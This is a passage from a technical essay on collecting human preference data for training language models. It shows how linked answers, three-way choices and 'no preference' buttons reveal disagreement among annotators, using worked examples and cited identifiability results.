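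Much of the privacy risk comes from the profiles and the free text, which aren't needed to find preference types. A random code for each person, like the one in OpenAI's summary data, is enough to link their answers. A publisher could reduce the risk further by changing each person's code every few answers, so that nobody could assemble a long record of one individual.

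## The smallest additions that tell the populations apart

Linking two answers from each person with a code is enough to separate the three example populations. One answer per person can also separate some of them if the question offers three items instead of two.

### A second, different question

Suppose each person compares A with B and then B with C, and the researcher stores the two answers together. In the opposed population, 70 per cent of people make each of the choices A over B and B over C with probability 0.75, and the other 30 per cent make each with probability 0.25. The share who make both is 0.7 × 0.75² + 0.3 × 0.25² = 0.4125. The same calculation for the other answers and populations gives this joint table:

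| Two answers from one person | Opposed | Part-indifferent | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | 41.25% | 37.5% | 36% |
| A over B, C over B | 18.75% | 22.5% | 24% |
| B over A, B over C | 18.75% | 22.5% | 24% |
| B over A, C over B | 21.25% | 17.5% | 16% |

In every column, 60 per cent choose A over B and 60 per cent choose B over C. If answers are anonymous, we can observe only these totals. The joint table also shows how well one answer predicts the other. Of the people who choose A over B, 69 per cent also choose B over C in the opposed population, compared with 62.5 per cent in the part-indifferent population and 60 per cent in the inattentive one. In the inattentive population the two answers are independent, so the joint share is 0.6 × 0.6.

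The top row exceeds 36 per cent by the covariance, across people, between their chances on the two questions. This covariance is 5.25 percentage points in the opposed population, 1.5 in the part-indifferent one and zero in the inattentive one. Each person's chance is the same on both questions here, so the sample sizes match those of the retest described earlier. Telling the opposed population from the inattentive one takes about 175 people, the opposed from the part-indifferent about 340, and the part-indifferent from the inattentive about 2,200. Unlike a retest, a new question gives people no earlier answer to remember and repeat.

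Asking each person a second, different question can also reveal which tastes go together, which repeating the first question cannot. Suppose half of one population likes both humour and brevity and the other half dislikes both. In another population, half the people like humour but dislike brevity, and the other half like brevity but dislike humour. Everyone chooses according to their taste with probability 0.75. In both populations, a single comparison on either feature splits evenly, and so does a repeat of it. But if each person answers one question about humour and one about brevity, 31 per cent of the first population choose both the funnier reply and the briefer reply, compared with 19 per cent of the second.

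A non-zero covariance is evidence of lasting differences, but the covariance can be zero even when people disagree persistently, because their tastes on the two questions may be unrelated. Lasting differences also need not be differences in taste. If 40 per cent of people hold the first order and 60 per cent always click at random, the joint table is the same as for the part-indifferent population, and no number of further comparisons would tell the two populations apart.

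### Estimating the variance of score gaps

Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to correct DPO training for disagreement. If d is the average gap between two replies' scores and V is the variance of that gap across people, the pair probability is approximately

σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Standard DPO leaves out the second term. Anonymous answers do not reveal V, but Shirali and colleagues show in Lemma 5.3 how to estimate it from two comparisons by each annotator.

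The first step is to train a model J on pairs of comparisons by the same person, possibly about different prompts. The label is 1 if the person chose the second reply both times and 0 otherwise. J therefore learns the product of a person's chances of choosing the second reply in each comparison, averaged across people.

They then apply J to one comparison taken twice. If q is a person's chance of choosing a given reply, this yields J₁ = E[q²]. Reversing the order of the replies in one of the two copies yields J₂ = E[q(1 − q)]. The sum J₁ + J₂ is E[q], the pair probability, so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of q. Near d, a small change in the score gap changes the probability by σ′(d) times as much, where σ′ is the slope of σ. Dividing by the square of that slope converts the variance of q into a variance of score gaps:

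V ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(d)².

For A against B in the opposed population, J₁ = 0.4125 and J₂ = 0.1875, so the variance of q is 0.0525 and the estimate of V is 0.92, compared with a true value of 1.01. In the part-indifferent population, the estimate is 0.26 and the true value is 0.29. In the inattentive population, both are zero.

The approximation breaks down when some preferences are very strong. For the earlier population in which a 30 per cent minority chooses A once in a thousand times, the formula gives a variance of about 3.4 even with the correct d, but the true variance is about 16. Even a good estimate of V does not guarantee a good estimate of d. In the opposed population, the average gap between A and B is 0.44. Ignoring disagreement gives 0.41, and the correction overshoots to about 0.53 because it does not account for the minority's gaps being much further from the average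 than the majority's.

If nobody in the data answered the same question twice, J has to generalize from different comparisons to identical ones. This is reasonable only if replies share features that people react to in the same way each time.

Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with 40 possible replies and three equally common types. Standard DPO favoured a compromise reply, whereas the corrected version favoured the replies with the highest average score. In a larger experiment with the language model Llama-3-8B, they tested a different method, which needs a label from every type on every pair and learns only from the pairs on which all types agree. It matched the true average on 71.7 per cent of test pairs, against 67.4 per cent for standard DPO. The correction used in the simulation, which needs only two linked answers, has not been tested on a language model.

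### Why whole types need at least three answers

Many different mixtures have the same variance of tastes. If half the population chose A over B and B over C with probability 0.83 each, and the other half with probability 0.37, the joint table would be almost identical to that of the opposed population. The table for two yes-or-no answers provides three independent shares of people, but a mixture of two types has five unknowns: the share of people in one type and two choice probabilities for each type. Allman and colleagues cite the mathematician Joseph Kruskal for the point that a two-way table never has a unique breakdown into two or more types.

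A third question brings the number of free shares to seven, which equals the number of unknowns. Kruskal's theorem implies that three answers per person then determine two types, up to relabelling, provided that the types have different answer probabilities on each question. The opposed and part-indifferent populations both meet this condition if each person compares all three pairs of items. Allman and colleagues extend the result to r types, which are generically identifiable from 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no questions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Five different questions are therefore enough for four types and seven are enough for eight, whereas repeating a single question would take seven and fifteen answers respectively.

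These results assume the number of types is known. For repeated answers to one question, Vandermeulen and Scott (2016), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models*, prove that one more answer per person removes this assumption. With 2m answers per person, a mixture of m types can be distinguished from every other mixture, however many types the other contains. Four answers per person would therefore be enough to establish that a population contains exactly two types.

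With many answers per person, a researcher could estimate each person's weights without identifying types. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are features. Their lemma assumes that the researcher knows each person's exact choice probabilities on those comparisons, so in practice each person would have to give many more answers.

### One choice among three items

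Now suppose each person answers only once, but chooses a favourite from A, B and C together. In the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to exp(score). People with the first order have scores of 2 ln 3, ln 3 and 0, which give weights of 9, 3 and 1, so they choose A, B and C with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. People with the reverse order choose them with probabilities 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13.

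| Population | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 50.8% | 23.1% | 26.2% |
| Part-indifferent | 47.7% | 29.2% | 23.1% |
| Inattentive | 47.7% | 29.2% | 23.1% |

When people choose among three items, opposite tastes no longer cancel out. If half of them rank the items A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, they choose A and C 38.5 per cent of the time each and B only 23.1 per cent of the time, because B is nobody's favourite. Indifferent people choose each item a third of the time, so B's share falls as people with opposite tastes replace indifferent ones. About 400 people are enough for an 80 per cent chance of telling the opposed population from the partly indifferent one.

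The inattentive and part-indifferent populations still produce exactly the same choice frequencies. People who click carelessly and people who are indifferent both choose each item a third of the time. With one answer from each person, the frequencies are the same whether 60 per cent of people click at random or everyone does so 60 per cent of the time. Offering more items would not help tell the two populations apart.

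If everyone holds some fixed strict order, the pair probabilities alone allow the share of people with the order C, B, A to be anywhere between 0 and 34 per cent. Adding the three-way shares narrows this to exactly 16.9 per cent in the opposed population and 10.8 per cent in the other two. The assumption is false for all three populations, so these figures describe a crowd with fixed orders that would give the same answers, not the populations themselves. The method stops working beyond three items. Four items have 24 possible orders and so 23 free shares, but choices from every possible set of them provide only 17 independent numbers.

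A mixture of two Bradley–Terry types over three items has five unknowns, and the pair probabilities and three-way shares together give five numbers. Tang showed earlier that these numbers almost always determine the two types when their proportions are known. The argument extends to unknown proportions, but it is unclear how to estimate the proportions efficiently.

Developers can lose this information if they convert three-way choices into pairs. *Rushes* (2026) describes a dataset in which known users choose one of several options, usually four, at points in a narrative. To suit standard training software, its creators also turn each choice into wins for the chosen option over each of the others. This is harmless if everyone shares one set of scores, because the ratio between two items' shares then doesn't depend on the other options. In the opposed population, though, people choose C from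 the three items more often than B, so the converted data would show C beating B 53 per cent of the time, whereas 60 per cent choose B when comparing the two directly. The software should instead treat each choice as a whole, as Chidambaram and colleagues do.

### When three-way choices reveal the distribution of tastes

Chidambaram and colleagues recommend three-way choices on the strength of a theorem by Bajari and colleagues, whose published version appeared in 2012 with Fox as first author. It concerns the random coefficients logit model. One choice per person identifies the whole distribution of the weights β if, as before, people's weights are independent of the features they see and the features vary continuously around zero. Two more conditions apply:

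- There are at least three options. In the economists' version, these are two products and the possibility of buying neither.
- The moments of β are finite and do not grow too fast (the Carleman condition), so that they determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

The choice noise must also be logistic, with the same known size for everybody.

To see what the third option adds, suppose J replies are identical and one more differs from them by z in a single feature. A person with weight β chooses the different one with probability e^(βz)/(J + e^(βz)). The second derivative of this expression at z = 0 is β² × J(J − 1)/(J + 1)³. With one alternative, J = 1 and the derivative is zero, so the second moment of β disappears from the data. With two alternatives it is 2β²/27, and the share choosing the different reply is

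P(z) = 1/3 + 2E[β] z/9 + E[β²] z²/27 − …

The proof must show that every higher derivative is also non-zero. Each one contains a polynomial in J with integer coefficients, and its first and last coefficients are 1 or −1. The only possible integer roots of such a polynomial are 1 and −1, so when J is at least 2, every derivative is non-zero and every moment is identifiable.

For two items, Bajari and colleagues need the further assumption of independent weights, which, as noted earlier, is a poor fit for preference types.

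Under the same conditions, two pairwise comparisons answered by the same person would also identify the distribution. If the comparisons have feature differences z and z′, and the person's choice probabilities are p and p′, then the series for the population average of (p − ½)(p′ − ½) begins with E[β²]zz′/16. Its later terms contain the other even moments of β, and single answers supply the odd moments. This is consistent with the need for three answers, because here the logistic model connects the choice probabilities on different questions.

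The two methods differ in whether they reveal that the model is wrong. Three-way choices from the inattentive population fit the logistic model perfectly, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that 60 per cent of people are indifferent. Linked comparisons would suggest that everyone has the same weight, 0.44, which implies a third moment of 0.44³, or about 0.085. But the third moment estimated from single answers is 0.53, so the researcher would discover that people's choices are not logistic.

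Identified quantities can still be hard to estimate. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that, under the conditions of Bajari and colleagues, the share of people whose weight falls below a given value is irregularly identified. So the error in estimating, for example, the share who dislike long replies shrinks more slowly than the usual rate, at which four times as many answers halve the error.

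### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices in the simulation described earlier, in which 30 per cent of users had one personality, 30 per cent had its exact opposite, and 40 per cent had a third. Each user chose one phrase, such as "act wild and crazy", from either two or three. Each of the 990 phrases in the set had a score of −1, 0 or 1 on a personality trait, and a personality was a list of five weights, one for each trait. The table shows how often the trained models agreed with each personality's choices.

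| Method | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Text clustering, pairs | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Text clustering, triples | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Expectation–maximization, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Expectation–maximization, triples | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

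EM's average accuracy on the two opposite personalities rose from 53.3 per cent with pairs to 58.4 per cent with triples. The models trained with known types averaged 76.7 per cent, so triples closed about a fifth of the gap. Accuracy on the third personality fell slightly. Average accuracy weighted by each personality's share of users rose from 58.0 to 60.4 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent with known types.

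The direction of the change fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. If each figure comes from 256 examples, as assumed earlier, the five-point rise for the opposites is about 1.7 standard errors. A choice among three phrases also gives more information than a choice between two, so results would probably improve somewhat even without the cancellation problem. The scoring favors the methods that train several models, because each personality's result comes from whichever model suits it best.

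The remaining gap does not count against the theorem, because a distribution can be identifiable without there being a good way to estimate it. Chidambaram and colleagues note that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may stop at a poor solution. The models with known types also had the advantage of a large training set, so the gap reflects more than the missing labels. The simulation also falls outside the theorem's conditions, because the phrases' scores take only three values and the theorem requires features that vary continuously.

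### What each addition identifies and what it costs

The other small change is to add a "no preference" button, which, as Saravanan and colleagues showed, reveals how common ties are. If people used the button as intended, 60 per cent of the part-indifferent population would press it when comparing A with B, and nobody in the opposed population would. In the inattentive population, 20 per cent would press it if the careless people chose the three buttons equally often. If the careless people always pressed "no preference" to finish the survey faster, the share would be 60 per cent and the population would again look part-indifferent.

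| Addition | What it identifies | Which worked populations it separates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again, linked | Persistent disagreement on that question | All three | A second answer, which memory may distort |
| Different question, linked | How tastes on the two questions go together | All three | A second answer and a code to link it |
| Three different questions, linked | Two whole types, if they differ on every question | All three | Two more answers and a code |
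| One choice among three items | The distribution of tastes, if the noise is logistic | Opposed from the other two | Reading a third item |
| "No preference" button | Share of responses with no strict preference | All three, if people use it as intended | Fewer answers that favour an item |

A person who compares A with B and then B with C reads three replies, the same number as for a three-way choice, and clicks only once more. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) argues that picking the best of many options becomes impractical as the set grows, and instead has one person make a series of pairwise comparisons.

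Linking answers from the same person often requires no new questions. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* reports that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or about 2.7 each. Some users must have voted at least twice, though the average does not show how many, and the operators could link those users' votes without recruiting anyone. For a website whose visitors never return, a third option or a "no preference" button is more practical.

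The right addition depends on how disagreement is modeled. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds that when a reward model gives each reply a mean and a variance, different means and variances can produce the same pairwise choice probabilities. It also proves that two anchor items remove this ambiguity. But with one answer per person, the variance would still mix differences between people with each person's own inconsistency.

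Measuring ties takes fewer answers than measuring persistent disagreement. The guarantee by Saravanan and colleagues requires a sixteenth as many answers from a form with a "no preference" button as pairs of repeated answers, because the button measures the share of ties directly. They suggest keeping single comparisons as the main source of data and collecting repeated answers from a smaller group. In the worked example, a developer with 100,000 single comparisons could ask 2,200 of the same people a second question, which would add about 2 per cent to the number of answers.
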